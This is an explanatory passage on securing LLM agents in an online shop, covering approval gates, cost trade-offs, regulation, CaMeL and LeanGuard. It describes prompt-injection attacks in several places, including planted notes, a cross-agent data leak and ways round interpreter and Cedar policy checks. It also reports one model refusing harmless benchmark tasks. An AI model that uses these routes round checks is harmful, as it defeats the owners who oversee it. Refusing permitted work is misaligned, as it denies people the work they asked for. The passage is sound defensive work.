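A model should not approve its own steps. Asking it whether it is sure adds little protection, because the same model answers, working from the same wrong assumption or planted note.

A model can also approve its own action indirectly, by setting a variable that the action depends on. In the Salesforce example, the transfer tool stays hidden from the model until a variable called `validation_passed` is true. The guide tells designers never to let the model set such a variable, because it might do so in one conversation and not in another. Prompt injection is a better reason, since an attacker could instruct the model to set the variable.

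Dayos's agent has a related weakness. It rates a ticket's urgency and complexity, then either resolves the ticket or passes it to a person. It can resolve "access requests" on its own but is not allowed to handle "permission modifications", and the two could easily look alike. If the agent misclassifies a permission change as an access request, it has in effect released that change, unless code separately restricts the tools available for each kind of ticket.

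The agent should not edit the rules, spending caps, credentials or tool lists that constrain it either, because one such edit could release every later action. Hsu and colleagues ask for an explicit list of prohibited actions alongside the permitted ones. For platforms that host many agents, they want software to make anything outside the permitted set unavailable. If the shop's agent keeps hitting a £50 cap that seems too low, it can draft a request to raise the cap.

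Destructive actions also need to be released by someone or something other than the agent that proposes them. The agent may list records that look obsolete and give its reasons, but it should not decide whether to delete them, because whatever misled it into proposing a wrong deletion will probably lead it to approve that deletion too. A capable model may well make fewer mistakes than a tired reviewer, which is a reason to try a separate model as the approver.

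### A cost formula

A designer can compare ways of releasing an action by estimating the expected cost of each proposal:

*p·m·L* + (1 − *p*)·*b·c* + *r*

- *p* is the share of proposals that are bad.
- *m* is the miss rate.
- *L* is the average loss when a bad proposal takes effect.
- *b* is the false-block rate.
- *c* is the cost of blocking a good proposal, including the cost of getting the job done some other way.
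- *r* is the cost of reviewing one proposal.

Who writes the action mainly affects *p*, and who releases it determines *m*, *b* and *r*. With no gate, *m* is 1 and both *b* and *r* are 0. If the action is unavailable, *m* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the cost is what the shop pays someone to do the work without the agent.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of proposed £40 refunds are bad, and that blocking a good one costs £4 in extra correspondence. Fixed rules miss 25% of the bad refunds and block 3% of the good ones. A person misses 10% and blocks 1%, but takes three minutes per refund, which costs £1.50.

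For deletions, each proposal is a batch of old records. Suppose 1% of batches are bad and a blocked batch costs £12, because an employee has to do the job by hand. Most bad batches cost £100 to restore from a backup, but one in a hundred destroys live records that nobody can recover and costs £300,000, so the average loss from releasing a bad batch is about £3,100. Fixed rules miss 10% of bad batches and block 5% of good ones. Having a person review batches after the rules cuts the miss rate to 2%, raises the false-block rate to 6% and costs £5 a batch.

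| Action | Release | *p·m·L* | (1 − *p*)·*b·c* | *r* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 refund | No one | £0.80 | £0 | £0 | £0.80 |
| £40 refund | Fixed rules | £0.20 | £0.12 | £0 | £0.32 |
| £40 refund | Person | £0.08 | £0.04 | £1.50 | £1.62 |
| Deletion | No one | £31.00 | £0 | £0 | £31.00 |
| Deletion | Fixed rules | £3.10 | £0.59 | £0 | £3.69 |
| Deletion | Rules, then person | £0.62 | £0.71 | £5.00 | £6.33 |
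| Deletion | Unavailable | £0 | £11.88 | £0 | £11.88 |

Having a person check every small refund costs twice as much as having no gate, because three minutes of someone's time costs more than the errors they would catch. On these numbers, human review becomes cheaper than fixed rules only for refunds above about £470. That threshold is sensitive to *p*, and falls to about £95 if larger refunds attract more fraud and 10% of them are bad. The shop's £50 cap is cautious under either assumption, and the owner could revise it after a few months of real data.

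The balance between *L* and *c* also affects how strict a gate should be. When a miss does far more harm than a false block, it makes sense to accept many false blocks to reduce misses. Huang and Zhou do this in a design for hospital triage, where the checking step leans towards rating patients as more urgent, because sending a critical patient to the waiting room is far worse than seeing a mild case too early.

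For deletions, fixed rules alone are the best option in the table, costing an average of £2.64 less per batch than rules plus a person. But suppose the agent proposes 1,000 batches a year and the shop could not survive a £300,000 loss. Under rules alone, the chance of that loss is about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. Adding a person lowers it to about 0.2% a year, or 2% over ten years. A company with thousands of shops could choose by average cost, because savings at most of them would pay for the occasional disaster, but an owner with one shop would not be in business to collect the later savings. Although review would cost her £5,000 a year and reduce her expected losses by only about £2,500, it may be worth buying, like insurance, to make a ruinous loss less likely.

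It would be cheaper for her to reduce the worst possible loss. If code limits how many records can be deleted in a day, and somebody has tested the backups, a £300,000 mistake becomes very unlikely no matter who releases the batch. It is sensible to decide first what annual chance of ruin is tolerable, rule out every arrangement that exceeds it, and then compare the average costs of the rest.

The formula also assumes that bad proposals arrive one at a time. A single planted note or software fault can produce hundreds of small refunds in an afternoon, so the total needs a limit even when each refund costs little. An attacker who looks for gaps in the rules would also raise *m*.

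### Assignments for the shop

The table below applies the criteria to the shop agent's ten operations, assuming that customers log in to an account, so code can identify them without relying on the model.

| Operation | Who writes it | Who releases it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Code, from the order the model picks | Fixed rules | Orders contain private data, and code can check that this one belongs to the logged-in customer |
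| Search the catalogue | Model | No one | The catalogue is public and a search changes nothing |
| Draft a reply | Model | No one | The draft stays inside the shop until someone sends it |
| Send the reply | Model writes the text, code fills in the address | Approver | Nobody can unsend it, and no rule can tell whether free text is true |
| Cancel an unshipped order | Code, from the order the model picks | Fixed rules if the customer has confirmed in their account, otherwise an approver | Trusted data show what the customer wants and whether the parcel has left, and at most one order is lost |
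| Refund £38.50 | Code, from the order and reason the model picks | Fixed rules | Code can check the price and earlier refunds, and the loss is small |
| Refund £400 | Code, from the order and reason the model picks | Fixed rules, then an approver | Rules can't judge the reason, and the possible loss can justify the cost of review |
| Change a delivery address | Code, from the address the customer enters in their account | Fixed rules, until the courier collects the parcel | The change can't wait, and the account login makes it harder for a stranger to divert the parcel |
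| Delete old records | Code alone, from the retention date | Fixed rules, then an approver | The worst loss could close the shop, and the job can wait |
| Edit its own permission rules | A person, outside the agent | Unavailable | One edit could release every later action |

Having a person approve every reply is the hardest assignment to keep up. If the shop answers 300 customers a day and each reply takes a minute to check, approval takes five hours a day. For routine questions, the model can instead choose from a set of standard messages, and code can fill in the tracking number and delivery date from the order. A rule can then check everything in the message that varies, so the approver needs to read only the free-text replies. The model may still choose the wrong message, but a customer who receives an accurate delivery date instead of the returns policy will probably write again.

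Code alone writes the deletions because choosing records by date needs no judgement. This should lower *p*, but a mistake in the date calculation would make every batch wrong until somebody noticed, whereas a model might misjudge one batch. The approver should therefore see the number of records, the cut-off date and a few sample records.

### What official rules require

Apart from payment law, the main official texts on human oversight leave almost all of these choices to the designer. The best known, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that fits the system's risk, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily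 on a machine's recommendations.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The only such requirement in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by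 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds seems to fall outside them. If the shop let it decide which customers could pay in instalments, that might count as credit assessment, and the owner would need legal advice before the 2027 date.

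Singapore's framework is more specific about agents, but it offers recommendations. IMDA gives permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve every £5 refund. But IMDA also describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount, and acknowledges that continuously overseeing every workflow is impractical at scale. The shop's table is consistent with that arrangement. IMDA prefers limits in code to limits in prompts, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules can't define the risk, as with harmful content.

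Financial supervisors have not settled this question either. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial and technology companies published the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework. It proposes real-time safeguards that keep agents within the mandates, policies and risk boundaries each institution sets in advance, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the framework also covers how to assess a proposed action before it runs and what records to keep, but is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

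In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on managing the risks of models. According to Hsu and colleagues, it leaves out generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. They think their own proposal could begin to fill this gap.

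## Having code build the operation from the model's choice

For the shop's refunds, the model picks an order and a reason, and code builds the rest. The model may still pick the wrong order or reason. But it can't misplace a decimal point or send money to a stranger's card, because it never writes an amount or a card reference.

### From a choice to an operation

The arrangement has five parts:

1. The developer writes a finite list of action types, such as `refund`, `cancel_order` and `send_standard_message`. The harness rejects any reply that names something else.
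2. Each action type takes typed arguments, and the type defines which values are possible. A reason might be one of five fixed words, and an order might be one of the logged-in customer's own.
3. Code looks up identifiers, such as the reference of the original payment, in trusted records.
4. Code calculates amounts, dates and totals.
5. An adapter, a small piece of code for each action type, turns the results into the exact request that the payment company or database expects.

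Bhattarai and Vu call their formal version a finite action calculus, written 𝓕 = (𝒜, 𝒯, 𝒫, σ). Here 𝒜 is the finite set of action types, 𝒯 is the type system for their parameters, 𝒫 is a set of policy conditions, and σ is the allow-or-deny check from the theorem about gates discussed earlier. A trusted adapter compiles each allowed action into the real tool call, and the model never writes the raw call for a privileged tool.

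A finite list of action types can still permit an unlimited number of operations. Their sample list for a research assistant includes `SendEmail(to, subject, body)`, in which the model writes all three arguments. They handle the danger with policy conditions, such as denying an email whose body contains confidential material. The shop can also narrow the action types. If `to` accepts only a customer number and code looks up the address, the agent can email only customers.

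Even short free text is a weaker type than a closed list of values, because an attacker can fit a message into it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a coding agent that needs information from untrusted documentation should receive it in a strict format, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", doubted this in a blog post with the same title. He pointed out that an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits the limit and spells out a command for deleting files.

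The adapters need as much care as the gate. An adapter that confuses pounds with pence gets every refund wrong, while a model may make that mistake only once in a thousand refunds. Bhattarai and Vu count adapters among the components the whole system must rely on, and want that set to stay small enough to audit.

### One refund, field by field

Suppose a logged-in customer writes that a vase was in pieces when she opened the box and that she would like her money back. Code gives the model her message, a list of her three most recent orders and five permitted reasons. The model replies:

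`{"action": "refund", "order": 4417, "reason": "arrived_broken"}`

Code then assembles the rest. The field names below are illustrative, since payment companies use different ones.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `refund` | Chosen by the model from the action list |
| Order | 4417 | Chosen by the model from the customer's three orders |
| Reason | `arrived_broken` | Chosen by the model from five reasons |
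| Customer | 20586 | Looked up from the login session |
| Original payment | `pay_83K1` | Looked up from the order |
| Currency | GBP | Looked up from the original payment |
| Item price, discount and delivery | £42.00, £7.00 and £3.50 | Looked up from the order |
| Earlier refunds | £0.00 | Looked up from the payment records |
| Amount | 3850 pence | Calculated |
| Duplicate key | `4417-refund-1` | Calculated from the order and the number of earlier refunds |

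The amount is 42.00 − 7.00 + 3.50 − 0.00 = £38.50. A model that wrote the figure itself might have copied the list price of £42.00 from the product page. The reason also affects the amount, because this shop refunds delivery for breakages but not for a change of mind. If the model had chosen `changed_mind`, the code would have calculated £35.00.

The adapter sends the payment company the payment reference, amount, currency and duplicate key, but no text written by the customer or the model. If the connection fails and the harness tries again, the key lets the company recognise the repeat and pay only once.

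Three orders and five reasons allow 15 refunds. Because the code subtracts earlier refunds, even someone who completely controlled the model's output could get no more than the price of those three orders, paid back to the cards used to buy them. The gate then checks a short, regular operation against its rules.

### When the model writes the database statement

Letting the model write the operation gives it far more ways to fail. Suppose the owner asks the agent to delete customers who haven't ordered since 2019 and don't receive the newsletter, and the model writes this in SQL, the language of most business databases:

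`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01' OR newsletter = false`

The statement is valid, so the database would run it. But the model wrote `OR` where the owner meant "and", so the shop would lose every active customer who doesn't take the newsletter. A reviewer who knew SQL might notice the mistake, but a single wrong word is easy to miss.

The alternative is a template that an engineer has written and tested:

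`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = ? AND last_order < ? AND newsletter = false`

Code fills the two placeholders with a customer number and a cut-off date. The database treats both as plain values, so neither can add a condition or start a second command. If the customer number is wrong, the most that can be lost is one old record of a customer who doesn't take the newsletter.

Templates suit operations the developer can foresee, but not an agent that answers questions such as which of two products has better sales prospects. For that case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider having the model write the query and the analysis code without ever reading the data that comes back. Text planted in the database then can't steer the model, but the model also can't look at a first result and notice that it needs a second query. A malicious question from the user can still produce harmful code, so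 they recommend running the code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything the code doesn't need.

*ToolFence* (2026) suggests that restricting an agent's tools but leaving the arguments free gives up much of the protection. The paper tests software that checks each tool call against what the user authorised, including whether sensitive arguments came from an acceptable source. The researchers attacked agents running Llama 3.3 70B through planted instructions and poisoned memories. The attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence, 5.1% with the full system, and 24.0% with only the argument checks removed. The agents completed about the same share of their tasks with the argument checks (44.3%) as without them (45.0%). This is indirect evidence for having code build the arguments, because the code in this experiment only checked arguments that the model had written. It does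 show that many attacks work by putting a new value into a permitted tool.

### Three patterns and what each one fixes in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. Three of their six patterns concern who decides the sequence of operations, and when.

| Pattern | What the model sees | Fixed in advance | Flexibility lost |
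|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request, but no results of actions | The list of actions, by the developer | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any follow-up based on a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The request while it plans, then tool results | Which tools run and in what order, by the model | Adding or changing a step after seeing a result |
| Code-then-execute | The request, while separate models without tools process untrusted text | A program, including its branches and how data moves between tools, by the model | Any step the program doesn't provide for |

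The refund above follows the action-selector pattern, with code filling in the arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this pattern, the most restrictive of the three, to a switch statement, which picks one branch from a fixed set. One version of their customer-service chatbot compares each message with a list of requests the developers expect and rejects reasonable requests that resemble none of them.

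Plan-then-execute gives the model more freedom. When asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and then emailing one named address. A planted calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but can't change the recipient or add a third step. However, the protection depends on what the tools in the plan can do. In another example, an assistant commits to using only `find` and `mv`, the commands for finding and moving files. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

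Both planning patterns also depend on the person making the request being honest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute does not prevent injections in the user's own prompt. That is acceptable for an assistant that works for the shop's owner, but it is a serious gap for the customer-facing agent, because some customers want money they aren't owed. If one of them asks for ten refunds, the fixed plan will contain ten refunds. The shop should therefore keep the action-selector for customers and use the planning patterns only for jobs that the owner or staff request.

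### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrive

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Willison, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. Suppose the shop's owner asks such a system to record the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. The program might look like this, in simplified form:

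```
email = get_latest_email(sender="lamp supplier")
date = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
set_restock_date(product="lamp", date=date)
```

A planning model reads the owner's request and the tool descriptions, but never the email, and writes the program in a subset of Python. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program line by line. The second line calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the email and return a date. If the email contains an order to cancel every lamp sale, nothing happens, because no line of the program cancels sales. The email can still cause the quarantined model to return a wrong date.

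The interpreter also records where each value came from and consults a policy before every tool call. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (2026), a banking agent's policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. When a risky value reaches a sensitive tool, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel, plus attacks hidden in the data. In the latest study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided each set of tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinating agent, then ran every agent with and without CaMeL. They switched off the policies, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning in advance.

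| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Without those refusals, its scores were 91.1% and 84.4%.

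The stronger models lose much less from planning blind, and this loss will probably keep shrinking. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL lowered its performance by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a fair argument against using CaMeL where a rare failure would do little harm, but a poor one for relying on the model alone, because these attacks come from a fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

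Turning the policies on lowers task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of the runs with policies off and 37.5% with them on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. Other tests on the whole benchmark show the same trade-off between usefulness and security. In *ToolFence*, CaMeL reduced successful attacks on agents running Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

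Many of the failures occur because the planner commits to a program before seeing any data. It has to know the format of a tool's answer to write code that reads it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool's description. Even then, some tasks need an extra step that becomes apparent only once a result arrives. CaMeL completed none of the more changeable tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026) with any of four models. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might do better.

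Operating a computer through its screen is even harder, because the planner has to foresee every pop-up. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. The programs in their version for screen use averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and that version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen as they worked.

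### Gaps in the interpreter

CaMeL's protection also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. When a program changes a variable because of secret data, the interpreter marks the variable as secret. But if the secret data cause the program to skip the line that would have changed the variable, the variable stays marked as public. Its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret, and a later line can send that value out. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text makes the interpreter treat that value as trusted.

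A planner can also undo the protection by writing a program that is too general. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some of Garby and colleagues' runs, the planner wrote a loop that read instructions from the file and could call any of the tools. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file then controlled the agent.

Connecting several protected agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a second agent that sent messages. The second agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The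 researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. A system that passes text from one model to another has the same problem even if it doesn't use CaMeL.

### Workflows that code runs

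CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each request, and usually nobody reads it before it runs. For a recurring job, an engineer can write the program once, test it, and have it call a model only at the steps that need judgement.

In *Building an internal agent*, Larson describes moving a job this way at Imprint, where engineers posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson wanted software to mark each post once its change had been merged into the main code. At first a model did the whole job, with a prompt to fetch the last ten messages, extract any link to a code change, check the change's status and add a "merged" emoji where appropriate. This usually worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that hadn't been merged, which reviewers then ignored. No step in this job needs judgement, because the code-hosting site already records whether a change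 is merged.

Larson added a setting that lets a Python script run a workflow in place of the model. The script has the same tools and can still call a model where one is useful. The company still starts every workflow with a model, then moves it to code if it proves unreliable or slow. Claude Code can almost always turn the old prompt into a working script at the first attempt, and engineers review the script before it runs hundreds of times. Larson gives no error rates for either version, so the account shows that the change was practical but not how much it helped.

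Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, arranges software development in a similar way. Ordinary code waits for the automated tests, picks the next task and pushes finished work to the shared repository. It calls a coding agent to write the code for a task, repair a failed build, respond to reviewers' comments and prepare a commit. Richardson found that an agent given the whole procedure in one prompt would sometimes stop partway through.

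Moving the sequence into code does not by itself restrict the model. Larson's scripts have the same permissions the model had, and a model called from a script can have full access to the tools. Richardson's agent can also run commands. For returns, once the warehouse has scanned the parcel, the shop's code could ask a model without tools to choose the reason for the return based on the customer's letter. This step would output one of five words, whatever the letter contained, and the code would then build the refund.

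### Wrong choices and missing actions

A well-formed operation can still be the wrong one. If the model invents an order number, the lookup fails and nothing happens. But if the customer bought two vases in separate orders and the model picks the order for the intact one, every lookup succeeds, and the refund looks like a correct one. Before paying, the shop can show her the item and the amount and ask her to confirm. This would catch an honest mix-up, but not a false claim that the vase arrived broken.

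Tracking where data came from has the same limit. Garby and colleagues built an agent with stricter tracking than CaMeL's, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill using the details in a text file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding the agent to act on file contents stopped the attack, but also prevented it from paying genuine bills that arrived as files. In one *ToolFence* test, the strictest setting let through 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals, all from a task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord".

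An attacker can also influence which branch of a fixed program runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent's prewritten step for dismissing such notices clicked on it. Similarly, if a shop's code pays a refund whenever a model judges that a photograph shows damage, a customer can get a refund with just a convincing photograph. That branch needs its own spending limit, even if the code builds the refund carefully.

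Some requests will fit no action on the list, so the list should include "none of these", which passes the conversation to a person. Without that option, the model has to force such requests into the nearest action. The owner can count how often the model chooses "none of these" and add an action when the same request keeps coming up. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a designer can extend the list to cover any legitimate use, as long as it never includes free-form execution.

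That works for refunds and address changes, but less well for a letter to a customer whose wedding present arrived a week late. The operation here is the wording itself, which code can't take from any record, so the letter still needs an approver.

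## Writing the rules that allow or deny a proposal

After code has built the £38.50 refund for the broken vase, the gate must allow or deny it. Its rules need the proposed call, facts from records that the model cannot write to, and the agent's previous actions. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses all three. It checks every tool call against rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check.

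### Facts the model cannot supply

The call shows what the agent proposes to do, but it is not evidence that the agent is allowed to do it. A rule that accepted `"customer_confirmed": true` from the model would have the same weakness as letting the model set `validation_passed` in the Salesforce example.

LeanGuard therefore takes its facts from the live database and a journal. When a call arrives, ordinary code reads the database and works out what the rules need, such as who owns the order and whether it has arrived. The journal records which calls the gate released, how each one ended and what the customer confirmed. Text inside a tool result never counts as a fact. If someone plants a false note that the customer has approved an exchange, the model may treat it as true, but the journal will still contain no confirmation.

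Even trusted records can be out of date or disagree. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for the last check before a high-risk action. The check classes each piece of required evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence satisfies a rule. Suppose the shop's database shows an order in the warehouse while the courier's system shows it on a van. The evidence conflicts, so the check would deny a cancellation until somebody confirmed where the parcel was.

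Wu and colleagues acknowledge that valid evidence can still be false. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, a rule that requires a scan before a refund will still accept that scan. Facts can also change after the check, so destructive actions need another check at execution.

### Permits, requirements and prohibitions

LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit puts an action in a class that the agent may perform, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a prohibition blocks the action outright. The gate allows a call exactly when

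(*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ *E*

Here the *p*s are the permits that apply to the call, the *r*s are the requirements, and the *f*s are the prohibitions. *E* is true if the code evaluated every relevant rule without an error. The gate allows the call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and *E* is true.

The shop's rules for refunds might be:

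- Permit: the agent may refund an order that belongs to the logged-in customer.
- Requirement: this refund and any earlier ones on the order add up to no more than the customer paid.
- Requirement: the total of recent refunds stays within a limit.
- Prohibition: the customer's bank is already reversing the payment, since she would then get her money back twice.

With this structure, a new permit can only widen what the agent may do, and a new requirement or prohibition can only narrow it. Permits deserve the most careful reading because a badly written one may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, whereas a badly written requirement will block some good refunds and customers will complain.

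In logic, any prohibition can be rewritten as a requirement. The LeanGuard rules for customer service state every "must not" as a requirement, so they contain no prohibitions. The choice between the two forms can matter when a fact is missing. If the service that reports bank reversals is down, for example, a careless program might treat "no answer" as "no reversal" and pay the refund. LeanGuard distinguishes a condition that is false from one that it can't evaluate, and denies the call in the second case.

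Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also denies by default and lets a prohibition override any permit, but it skips any rule that produces an error, according to its documentation. Skipping a permit can only lead to a denial, but skipping a prohibition can let a forbidden action through. The cloud-computing blog One Cloud Please gives an example in which a rule forbids connections to an administrator's address unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For outside connections, the software leaves the field out instead of setting it to false, so the prohibition produces an error, Cedar skips it, and a general permit lets the connection through.

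A designer using Cedar can avoid this by putting the condition in the permit. Cedar's security guide also covers checking rules against a schema, which declares the fields a request may contain. As a last safeguard, the harness can deny any request for which Cedar reports an error, since Cedar's response lists the rules that failed.

### One exchange, from denial to release

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the process with a customer who wants to exchange an item she has received. While looking up her order, the agent reads a planted note saying she has already approved the exchange. It then proposes an exchange that puts the price difference on an attacker's gift card. The table shows how the main rules apply to this call and to a corrected one.

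| Rule | Source of the facts | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the exchange tool | Policy | Holds | Holds |
| The customer owns the order | Login and order record | Holds | Holds |
| The order has arrived | Order record | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody has exchanged this order before | Journal | Holds | Holds |
| The payment method is on her account | Account record | Fails | Holds |
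| She confirmed this exact exchange | Confirmation record | Fails | Holds |
| Result | | Deny | Allow |

After the first call, LeanGuard returns the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer to confirm. The agent asks her. Ordinary software, not the model, then shows her the item, the price difference and the payment method on a separate screen, and she confirms. The agent can use that confirmation only once, and only for an exchange with those details. When the agent repeats the call with a payment method from her account, the gate records the call in the journal and releases it.

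The hint helps the model but does not affect what the gate allows. If the model ignored the hint and reported to LeanGuard that the customer had agreed, the second call would also fail.

### Rules about earlier events

Some rules can't be checked against the current state of the database. LeanGuard has three operators for conditions on the past.

| Operator | True when | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
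| ONCE | A matching event happened earlier | The warehouse scanned the returned parcel before the refund |
| PREVIOUS | The condition held at the preceding relevant event | The agent's last look at this order showed it unshipped |
| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event | The customer has stayed logged in since she proved her identity |

It is easy to choose the wrong operator. If an address change required only that the customer had logged in ONCE, the rule would still allow the change after she logged out and somebody else sat down at the same computer. With SINCE, the rule can require that she has not logged out since she logged in. A rule can also limit each operator to events within a certain time, or to events about the same customer, conversation or order. Without a limit to the same customer, PREVIOUS might refer to another customer's unshipped order.

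An "at most once" rule requires that no matching event has happened yet, so it depends on when the journal records an event. Suppose the gate records a refund only when the payment company reports success. If the connection drops after the company has paid, the journal shows no refund and the gate allows another. LeanGuard instead records a reservation before the tool runs and keeps it if the outcome is unknown. The drawback is that if the refund actually failed, it stays blocked until somebody investigates. The duplicate key in the shop's refund request also protects against a second refund, but many tools have no such key.

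### A spending limit

History also matters when every action is acceptable but the total is not. Refunds of £49 to four hundred customers would each pass the £50 cap and together cost £19,600, so the shop needs a requirement on the running total:

*S* + *x* ≤ *B*

*S* is the amount refunded in the past 24 hours, *x* is the proposed refund and *B* is the limit. If *B* is £2,000, the gate allows 40 refunds, totalling £1,960, and denies the next.

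*S* must include refunds that the gate has released but the payment company hasn't finished processing. Otherwise, with £1,940 already paid, two copies of the agent could each propose a £49 refund at once. The gate would calculate a total of £1,989 for each proposal, but the two refunds together would bring the total to £2,038. LeanGuard's reservations count towards a limit as soon as the gate records them. The gate still has to check the total and make the reservation in a single step, so that it can't release another refund between the two.

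The period should also roll forward instead of restarting at midnight. If it restarts, an attacker could spend £2,000 at 23:55 and another £2,000 ten minutes later. Even a well-designed limit will block honest customers when a batch of vases arrives broken, so refunds above the limit should go to an approver.

### Results from LeanGuard

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company under written policies. They wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without the guard, with a guard that returned only a denial, and with a guard that also returned the failed rules and a hint.

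| | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Executed calls that the rules forbid | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs. Most broke a rule about earlier steps or the current state, as an agent would by cancelling a flight that has already left. The true number of forbidden calls is probably higher, because the researchers could not reconstruct afterwards whether a customer had consented. In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

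The zeros are guaranteed by design, as the paper acknowledges, because LeanGuard runs only the calls that its rules allow, whether or not those rules are good. The result does confirm that the software worked as designed in every run. The researchers also proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the code evaluating the rules matches a separate mathematical definition of the rules' meaning. That proof rules out a class of programming errors, but it assumes that the facts are accurate and that the agent can't reach the tools any other way.

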